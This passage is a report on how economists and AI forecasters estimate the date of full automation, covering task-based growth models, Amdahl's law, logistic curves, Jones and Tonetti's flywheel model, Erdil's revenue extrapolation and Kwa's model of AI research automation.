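# Inferring the time to full automation from early automation and productivity data

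## What full automation means and what the early data measure

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task in a given field of work, or in the whole economy. Economists and AI researchers try to estimate when it will happen from existing data, such as the share of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up workers, and national productivity growth. Their estimates range from a few years to many decades, partly because they disagree about how automation proceeds. They also predict different events, or measure AI at different stages, from laboratory tests to its effect on the national accounts.

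### Tasks and fields

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as debugging a program or checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Much recent labour economics starts from tasks. *Tasks at Work* (2026) describes an approach in which producing any good or service requires completing a set of tasks, which are assigned to workers or machines. The automated share, written *f*, is the fraction of tasks that machines do without human labour. The automation curve shows how *f* changes over time or as AI improves.

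The number depends on whether a researcher weights tasks equally, by the hours they take or by the wages paid for them, and on how good the output must be for a task to count as done. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. The graders found 60% of the outputs usable without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that were better. The sample leaves out purely physical work and any task on which the researchers' screening predicted a time saving below 10%, so none of these percentages is a share of all the work in the economy.

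Forecasts also differ in the work they cover. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts only the automation of AI research and development in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Other forecasts cover remote work, meaning anything a person can do through a computer. Automating the whole economy would also include nursing, plumbing and other physical work, and could plausibly take many years longer.

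The whole economy may never reach full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, for instance by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assumes that the level of complexity machines can handle rises over time. If task complexity has an upper limit, machines pass it at a finite date. If it has no limit, the automated share keeps rising but some work always remains for people. Kwa's curve also approaches 100% without reaching it, so his headline figure is for 99%.

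### When machines can, when it pays, when firms do

"The date of full automation" can refer to any of these:

- the capability date, when machines can do every task;
- the cost date, when they can do every task more cheaply than people;
- the adoption date, when firms actually use them for every task.

This report dates full automation by the capability date, but many published forecasts mix that date with one of the others. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". That wording combines capability with cost and leaves out adoption. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents about every *occupation* instead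 of every task, and the 50% year was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by about 70 years. One possibility they raise is that some respondents took the question about occupations to require adoption, despite the instruction.

The gap between capability and cost is easier to measure. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine produces more of it per dollar than a worker does. Test scores give little information about when that happens. METR (2026) notes that letting a model run until its success rate stops rising amounts to reporting its score at the highest reasonable level of spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the cost of the work the missing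 piece of information in charts of the length of task AI can complete.

METR has introduced an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending at which AI agents become more expensive than human labour. METR tested this on a speedrun, a contest to make a computing job run faster, in which people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each additional 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models, each of which could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR calls the cost figure for human labour very uncertain.

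*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates which tasks firms could profitably automate with computer vision (software that interprets images). These tasks account for about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*. Even if costs fell by 20% a year, vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms to automate, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team therefore expect a burst of automation in tasks that are already profitable to automate, then a slower roll-out that depends on cheaper systems or new business models. The team noted that the roll-out would speed up if costs fell faster or if AI were sold as a shared service, which is how developers now sell general-purpose models.

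A firm can also automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the degree of automation as something a firm optimises, and partial automation can be the cheapest option. Full adoption may come later still, or never, because a firm can keep one inexpensive person in a process that machines otherwise run, and the point of some roles, such as jury service, is that a human fills them.

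### From AI capability to national statistics

A new AI system affects economic statistics in steps. First, the system can do more tasks to an acceptable standard than earlier systems could. Firms and workers then hand some of those tasks to it, and they produce more, or produce the same amount in fewer hours. Eventually, a statistical agency publishes the change. Each kind of early data measures one step, and anyone who uses it to forecast a later step must make assumptions about what happens in between.

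Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure capability. The grading exercise by Mertens and colleagues does too, but on more realistic work. Uplift studies measure a later stage. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a group of workers, and the most reliable way to measure it is to give AI to a random subset of them and compare their output with that of the rest. Usage surveys and analyses of chat logs measure adoption. A high rate of use does not imply a high automated share, because someone who consults a chatbot every day may still be doing every task themselves with its help.

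The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs combined, chiefly labour and capital. Growth in labour productivity roughly equals TFP growth plus contributions from capital per hour worked and from the workforce's skills and experience. A company that buys more computers can therefore raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Better management and economies of scale affect both measures, so neither isolates the effect of AI. Paid hours also include coffee breaks and machine downtime, so if AI saves an employee an hour and they stay at work but produce nothing extra, measured productivity doesn't change.

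The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US labour productivity outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Data on total factor productivity (TFP) take longer to appear, and the bureau did not release its 2025 results, *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, until November 2026.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu alongside more than a dozen others. Acemoglu starts with the share of tasks AI could affect and works out the resulting gain in TFP. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of US tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). Firms save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or about 1.2% of labour costs overall. Labour is only part of the cost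 of production, so the gain in TFP is smaller, at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

Every factor in that product is open to dispute. For example, Acemoglu takes the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and applies it to AI in general. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The forecasts Cunningham collects go as high as 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

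### From automated share to uplift

The simplest link between the automated share and uplift follows from counting hours. Suppose a unit of output takes a worker one hour, and a machine takes over tasks that used to fill a fraction *f* of it. If the machine needs almost no time, the worker now spends 1 − *f* hours on each unit and completes 1/(1 − *f*) units per hour:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

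Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With 37.5% of the work automated, uplift is 1/0.625 = 1.6. With 95% automated, it is 20. Kwa's model uses the formula with a guess that machines did between 25% and 50% of AI research and development in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The formula also works in reverse, so if it holds, a trial that finds an uplift of 1.6 implies that AI has taken over 37.5% of the work.

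The formula uplift = 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of work automated, holds when the automated tasks take almost no time, the remaining tasks take as long as they did before, and workers put all the time they save into those remaining tasks. The first condition matters more as automation advances. If the machine takes a tenth of the time a person did, and the worker has to wait for it, uplift is 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/10). At 37.5% automated, that gives 1.5 instead of 1.6, but at 95% it gives 6.9 instead of 20.

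The formula also assumes that tasks are combined in fixed proportions, so extra output on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Economists measure how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a firm can do more of the tasks that machines do cheaply and get by with less of the others. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks left to people become "weak links" that limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

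### The logit scale

On a percentage scale, automation can seem to stop just below 100% while the remaining human work is still shrinking fast. Many forecasters therefore use the logit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of automated to unautomated work, *f*/(1 − *f*). An S-shaped logistic curve is a straight line on this scale.

| Automated share *f* | *f*/(1 − *f*) | Logit | Uplift, 1/(1 − *f*) |
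|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 100 |

The four percentage points from 95% to 99% cover more distance on the logit scale (1.65) than the thirty points from 20% to 50% (1.39). If a field took two years to go from 20% to 50% and stayed on a straight logit line, it would reach 95% about 4.2 years after reaching 50%, and 99% about 2.4 years after that. A straight line through the raw percentages would put 99% only 3.3 years after 50%.

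Kwa assumes that automation follows a logistic curve, partly because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and partly because of an intuition that, past the halfway mark, each further unit of AI progress automates a constant fraction of the remaining labour.

### What an observation can settle

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. In its odds form, for a near date *N*, a distant date *D* and a piece of evidence *E*, it reads:

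$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the date is near divided by its probability if the date is distant. For example, someone might consider a near date and a distant date equally likely, then see a year of ordinary productivity growth. If they think such a year had a 60% chance given a near date and a 90% chance given a distant one (invented figures), the ratio is two thirds, and their probability of a near date falls from 50% to 40%. If they think it had a 90% chance either way, the ratio is 1 and their belief should not change, even if the observation seems to favor one side.

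If every result that a kind of data could produce has a likelihood ratio of 1, the data cannot separate the hypotheses, and the hypotheses are called not identifiable from those data. For example, two automation curves might coincide up to 40% and diverge after that. No measurement taken below 40% can distinguish them, however precise or often repeated, so an observer has to find another kind of evidence or wait until automation passes 40%.

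The early data have three competing interpretations. The first, represented by Jones and Tonetti, is that decades of automation have left growth steady because essential human tasks constrain output, and that today's modest productivity figures suggest large effects are a long way off. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this point about bottlenecks. The opposite view, represented by Kwa, is that the automated share of AI research is already substantial, AI is improving quickly, and the share will follow an ordinary logistic curve to 99% in the early 2030s. The third is that weak early effects are consistent with both a near and a distant date. The economist Philip Trammell offers an argument for this view in *Workflows and Automation*, which shows that automating the first few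 tasks in a closely linked group may add almost nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then adds much more. In his example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day coding and half debugging. If debugging takes twice as long on code that someone else wrote, an AI that does all the coding saves no time.

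## The view that slow growth so far points to a distant date

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In that time the country adopted electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper within half a century. They might naturally have guessed that the economy would become unrecognisable, but growth stayed at about 2%.

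One possibility, which Jones calls pessimistic, is that growth would have slowed without these inventions and that AI is merely the latest one to keep it going. He puts more weight on weak links. He and Tonetti built a model of the US economy to measure how much past growth came from automation and to project the process forward. In their work, full automation covers every task, including physical ones.

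### From tasks to output

Jones and Tonetti assume that total output *Y* depends on the quantity *Y*ᵢ of every task *i*:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here αᵢ is the weight of a task, *Z* collects other influences on productivity such as product quality, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is the same for all tasks. Their baseline is σ = 0.3. The exponent on *Y*ᵢ is then about −2.3, so a scarce task adds a large term to the sum and lowers *Y*, while a task in unlimited supply adds nothing. Making some tasks infinitely abundant therefore raises output but does not make it infinite.

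Labour or capital can do each task:

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

The two ψ terms are the amounts of the task that one unit of capital and one unit of labour can produce. With *r* as the cost of a unit of capital and *w* as the wage, a firm uses machines when

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_{\ell i}}{w}$$

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and checks 15 invoices, while a machine costs $10 an hour and checks four. The worker checks 0.5 invoices per dollar and the machine 0.4, so the worker keeps the task. Once the machine can check five an hour, the cost per invoice is equal and the firm is ready to switch.

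When a machine replaces a worker, the switch itself adds nothing to TFP because their costs are equal at that point. TFP rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

The results depend on the low value of σ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously, but its price fell even faster, as expected when σ is below 1.

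### Accounting for growth since 1950

The next step is to split past TFP growth between machines and everything else. Writing *g* for growth rates and *s*ₖ for capital's share of income, the model implies

$$g_{TFP} = (g_Z + g_\ell) + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

The first bracket is baseline growth, which comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources. The second is the difference between the rates at which machines and people improve. It is weighted by capital's share because only some tasks use machines.

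For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth averaged 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. To find baseline growth, Jones and Tonetti start with labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from automation, which concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds *x*/(1 − σ). They estimate *x* at 1.7%, so the effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, slightly more than the whole 2.3%. Baseline growth is therefore about −0.1%, and machines' faster improvement must account for all TFP growth. That requires machines to improve about 3.6 points a year faster than people. In all six sectors they study, the gap was at least 3 points.

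These figures are bounds that hold only if firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved at their historical rate but firms could use them only for tasks already automated in 1950. Output of those tasks would have become so abundant that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Freezing automation in 1987 instead would have removed 57% of growth in motor vehicles and 20% in computer manufacturing.

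Economic growth did not speed up even as machines took over many more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms went on automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the share would take another 173 years to reach 99% (ln(0.19/0.01)/0.017). At the computer sector's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 70 years. Both figures assume a constant pace, whereas the pace rises in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts.

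### How they measured automation

No statistical agency counts automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential to an industry both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. They then averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they called these estimates the "weak link" in their own results. They put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more in that version, and at 3 in the version of 29 March.

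Halving the automation rate raises baseline growth in private business from −0.1% to 1.1% a year and cuts the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but their formula implies a ceiling on the loss they could demonstrate. Capital's share was 42% in 2023 and cannot fall by more than that, so the ceiling is 0.42 × 0.1, or about 0.04 points a year. That is less than 4% of TFP growth, compared with 87% in the baseline case.

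The choice of σ matters less here. The freeze still removes at least 57% of TFP growth with σ = 0.1, and 134% with σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have shrunk.

A lower automation rate would not mean that full automation is closer, since firms would have been automating the remaining tasks more slowly. But it would mean that most past growth came from something other than automation. Past growth would then be a poor guide to the effects of more automation, and this view depends on using it as one.

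### The value of unlimited machine output

A separate calculation doesn't use the ChatGPT estimates at all. Suppose that some group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of all costs, and that machines become infinitely productive at them. In a competitive market, the group's cost share equals its share of the sum inside the production function. When its output goes to infinity its term falls to zero, because the exponent is negative. The other tasks still contribute what they did before, a fraction 1 − *s* of the old sum. If *Y*′ is the new level of output, then

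$$\left(\frac{Y'}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = 1-s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 0.3, unlimited software would multiply GDP by (1/0.98)^0.43, a gain of 0.9%. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third of GDP, which is half of all labour income. Unlimited cognitive work would then multiply GDP by 1.5^0.43. They report this as a gain of 18%, though it is 19% without their rounding. The table shows how much these gains depend on σ.

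| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Cognitive work (half of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 700% |

The last column uses a broader definition from Jones's journal article. Conversable Economist reports the article's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same result with σ = 0.2.

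The formula holds output of all the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out a large part of what automation normally does, which is to free people for other work. If everyone who used to do cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. With σ = 0.3, the gain from automating a third of GDP would then be about 48% instead of the published 19%. That is still a modest gain from infinite productivity, and retraining millions of office workers as nurses and electricians would take years.

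The formula also leaves out new ideas. An economy with unlimited cognitive labour would presumably invent things faster, including machines for the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their forecasts.

### Two forecasts

In the forecasting model, society spends part of its output on research. The resulting ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks. Output then rises, and research spending rises with it. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel and simulate it with two sets of parameters.

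The first treats AI as a continuation of historical patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The January version put that gain at 19%. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a talk on it as forecasting explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

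The second case assumes that AI breaks with the past and that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a mathematical limit, meaning that growth has gone beyond what the model can describe. Jones's May 2026 slides show somewhat faster growth in both cases, reaching 13% by 2040 in the second.

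The strength of the flywheel depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. With *g*ᵧ as the growth rate of total GDP, about 3% a year, it is approximately

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_\ell + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. Assuming that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, private business, with an automation rate of 1.7%, has a Φ of (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. The computer sector, with an automation rate of about 4%, has a Φ of about 2. Private business is so close to the boundary that an automation rate above 1.75% would put it on the explosive side, and the estimates from ChatGPT are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.7% from 1.8%. In practice, the difference would take decades to show in the model's long-run paths.

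The model alone doesn't imply a distant date, since one of its two calibrations reaches an explosion within about 35 years. The argument for a distant date depends on the slow calibration describing the present better. Growth so far fits it better. The fast calibration has income per person growing at more than 4% a year from the start, about twice the latest annual rise in US labour productivity. But it applies the computer sector's pace to the whole economy immediately, whereas a gradual transition from the slow pattern to the fast one would begin with ordinary growth. Jones and Tonetti expect a mixture of the two patterns.

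### Extrapolating AI revenue

Erdil (2025) infers a distant date from much more recent data in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay published by the research group Epoch AI. The essay forecasts the full automation of remote work, a narrower event than the one Jones and Tonetti model. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years, or roughly 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years.

Erdil starts by arguing that people who expect full automation within a few years are extrapolating something, often without saying what. No benchmark measures how much of remote work AI can do. Labour's share of US income is a poor alternative, because extending its trend gives a date a century or more away. He settles on revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use.

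To turn revenue into a date, he estimates how much the world pays for remote work:

1. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. Together that makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a simple worldwide figure is $30 trillion.
3. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he reduces it to $20 trillion.

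If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by roughly $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, $20 trillion is about 250 years away, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He prefers a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the eighth takes 12.

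He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, or about ten doublings in a decade. After adjusting for inflation, he counts at most two more doublings in the 25 years since.

Erdil supports the 20-year figure with a calculation about computing power. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the human brain to do the same remote work, because its advantage over people shrinks on tasks that evolution has optimised people for. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents were doing in 2025. If chip prices keep falling on trend and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, in 20 years AI will have around ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. At the end of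 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains.

The weakest step is the revenue threshold, which assumes that AI companies will earn about as much as the workers they replace did. If AI could do all remote work at a tenth of the cost, revenue might be only $2 trillion at full automation, and with annual doubling it would reach that threshold more than three years sooner. Jones and Tonetti's evidence on computers suggests that such a fall in price is likely, since spending on an abundant input can shrink as a share of income even while its use grows rapidly.

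On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sharmake reposted the essay, one reader raised an objection in the opposite direction, arguing that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI and not what AI produces. Companies can buy chips for years because they expect automation that has not happened. Erdil had partly answered this by looking at output. AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, and that figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release despite large gains in capability.

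### Would AI change the pattern?

Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast assumes that AI will affect the economy in much the same way as earlier machines did. Coey questions this assumption at several points. For example, in the model a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong incentives to direct research at whichever tasks are holding back production. A partial reply is that companies have always had these incentives. The estimated automation rate since 1950 already includes their efforts to remove their most expensive bottlenecks, and it is still under 2% a year. The objection shortens the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than before, not just more profitable to remove.

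Coey also notes that the model cannot represent AI improving AI, because it doesn't distinguish AI research from other research. In his essay, Erdil replies to the strongest version of this idea, in which software improvements alone set off an explosion. He argues that AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, so a lack of these would soon limit the gains from adding automated researchers. He called these arguments "not very strong", and in 2025 gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within the decade without much growth in computing power.

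A third objection concerns the parameters of the research process. The model describes the growth of the idea stock *Q* as

$$\dot{Q} = \bar{q}\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

where *R* is research spending and *q̄* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to more spending, and φ measures whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and φ = −2, which means that ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. Coey suggests that AI could raise both numbers, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

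The model can be used to estimate how large the change would have to be. Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), so raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase the private-business value of Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the explosive range. Jones and Tonetti approximate the time until an explosion as 1/((Φ − 1)*g*), where *g* is initial growth. With 2% growth, the explosion would be almost 120 years away if φ were −1 and 27 years away if φ were 0. These estimates are probably too short, since the formula gives 23 years for the computer calibration and the full simulation takes about 40. In the model, a moderate improvement in research would therefore lead to an explosion eventually, but not soon. A drastic improvement could bring the explosion within a working lifetime.

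Coey proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input alongside labour and capital. This may change the model less than it appears to, because capital can already do a task without people. An AI worker is then a machine with a high ψₖ, and the key factor is how quickly ψₖ rises on the hardest tasks. A different proposal, to let people and machines do the same task jointly, would change the model more, because better machines could then make people faster at the bottleneck tasks.

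Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The post responded to the January version of the paper, and the fast calibration in the 29 March version partly addresses the complaint that the forecasts ignored recent progress in AI.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but disputes how long people will remain the weak links. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In his view, AI became capable of general learning about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show the effect.

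The disagreement is clearest over particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Such lists have a poor record. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, but systems that learn from data proved them wrong.

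However, McCluskey's date depends on robots progressing much as software has. The main evidence for rapid progress is METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and those tasks are done on computers. McCluskey argues that the trend will carry over to physical work because robot software can now learn well enough that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for driverless vehicles in 2005. Most of that development came before today's general-purpose models, so the example is weaker evidence about robots built on those models.

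Even if McCluskey is right about robots, some weak links would remain. He expects limits on energy to constrain growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds limits on land and natural resources. Such limits could keep growth well below 30% a year even in an economy where machines can do every task. Slow growth would then be weak evidence of how close full automation is, because these limits, rather than a shortage of human labour, would be holding output back.

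## The view that rising task automation points to a near date

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms have automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. AI research seems to be getting automated much faster. Kwa has suggested that machines did at most 20% of it at the start of 2025 and perhaps 37.5% a year later. If so, they took over at least 22% of the remaining human work in that year.

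There are other reasons to expect AI research to be automated quickly. Researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, their employers can use new AI systems before anyone else, and each system helps to build the next. People who expect a near date therefore tend to forecast when AI research and development, or just the coding within it, will be automated, and treat the rest of the economy as a later step. National productivity growth at its usual rate is weak evidence against them, since AI research employs only a tiny part of the workforce.

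### Kwa's two equations

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model in his METR note, which he meant as a simpler and more robust version of an existing one. One equation describes how research improves algorithms:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

*S* is the efficiency of AI algorithms, *C* is computing power and *L* is human labour. Dividing *L* by 1 − *f* multiplies labour by the uplift from Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, keeping the same percentage growth takes twice the research input if β is 0.3, and ten times if β is 1.

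The other equation turns capability into automation:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E}$$

*CS* is effective compute, and *E* is the amount of it at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks. The equation is a logistic curve written on the logit scale. Kwa calls *v* the automation velocity and states his assumption about it in terms of 1/*v*. Raising the share of tasks AI can do by one logit, for example from 50% to 73%, requires multiplying effective compute by *e*^(1/*v*).

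| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Automated share, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 (4.5 to 67 times more effective compute per logit) |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

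Kwa describes these ranges as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He runs the simulation many times, each time drawing a random value from each range. In the median run, automation reaches 99% in 2032.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. At the start of 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). With 1/*v* at the middle of its range, automation rises by 0.9 logits a year. Going from 37.5% to 99% is a rise of 5.1 logits, which takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. The simulation gives a somewhat later date, as expected, because growth in computing power slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find.

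The model predicts a near date even though it accounts for bottlenecks. It uses Amdahl's law, which treats every task as essential and so is a stricter version of the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. The assumption that computing power can partly make up for scarce labour in research does favour an early date. But when one reader instead assumed that labour and computing power limit each other, the date moved by only about two years.

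The same reader then switched off algorithmic progress entirely, and automation still reached 99% by 2045, so growth in computing power and the assumed automation curve are together enough to produce full automation within two decades. Erdil argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit what automated researchers can achieve. That argument counts strongly against a sudden explosion in capability, but Kwa's forecast doesn't depend on such an explosion.

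Kwa found that β and *v* affect the date most. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034. For 1/*v* alone to push the median to 2036, it must exceed 3.6, which means each logit requires 37 times more effective compute. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because David Rein, his colleague at METR, puts 1/*v* between 2.1 and 4.2, a range that extends well above 3.6. Kwa has since said that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's output.

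### The AI Futures Model and the length of tasks

Kwa's model has eight parameters and simplifies the AI Futures Model, which has 33. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built the larger model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into stages. AI first takes over coding, then "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. The coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff.

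To estimate when that milestone would arrive, the project's forecasters started with METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need and extended the trend until it reached that length. One median guess was about 125 years of human work.

The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The project argues that it should be, because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The horizon must therefore become infinite at some point, which could never happen through steady doubling.

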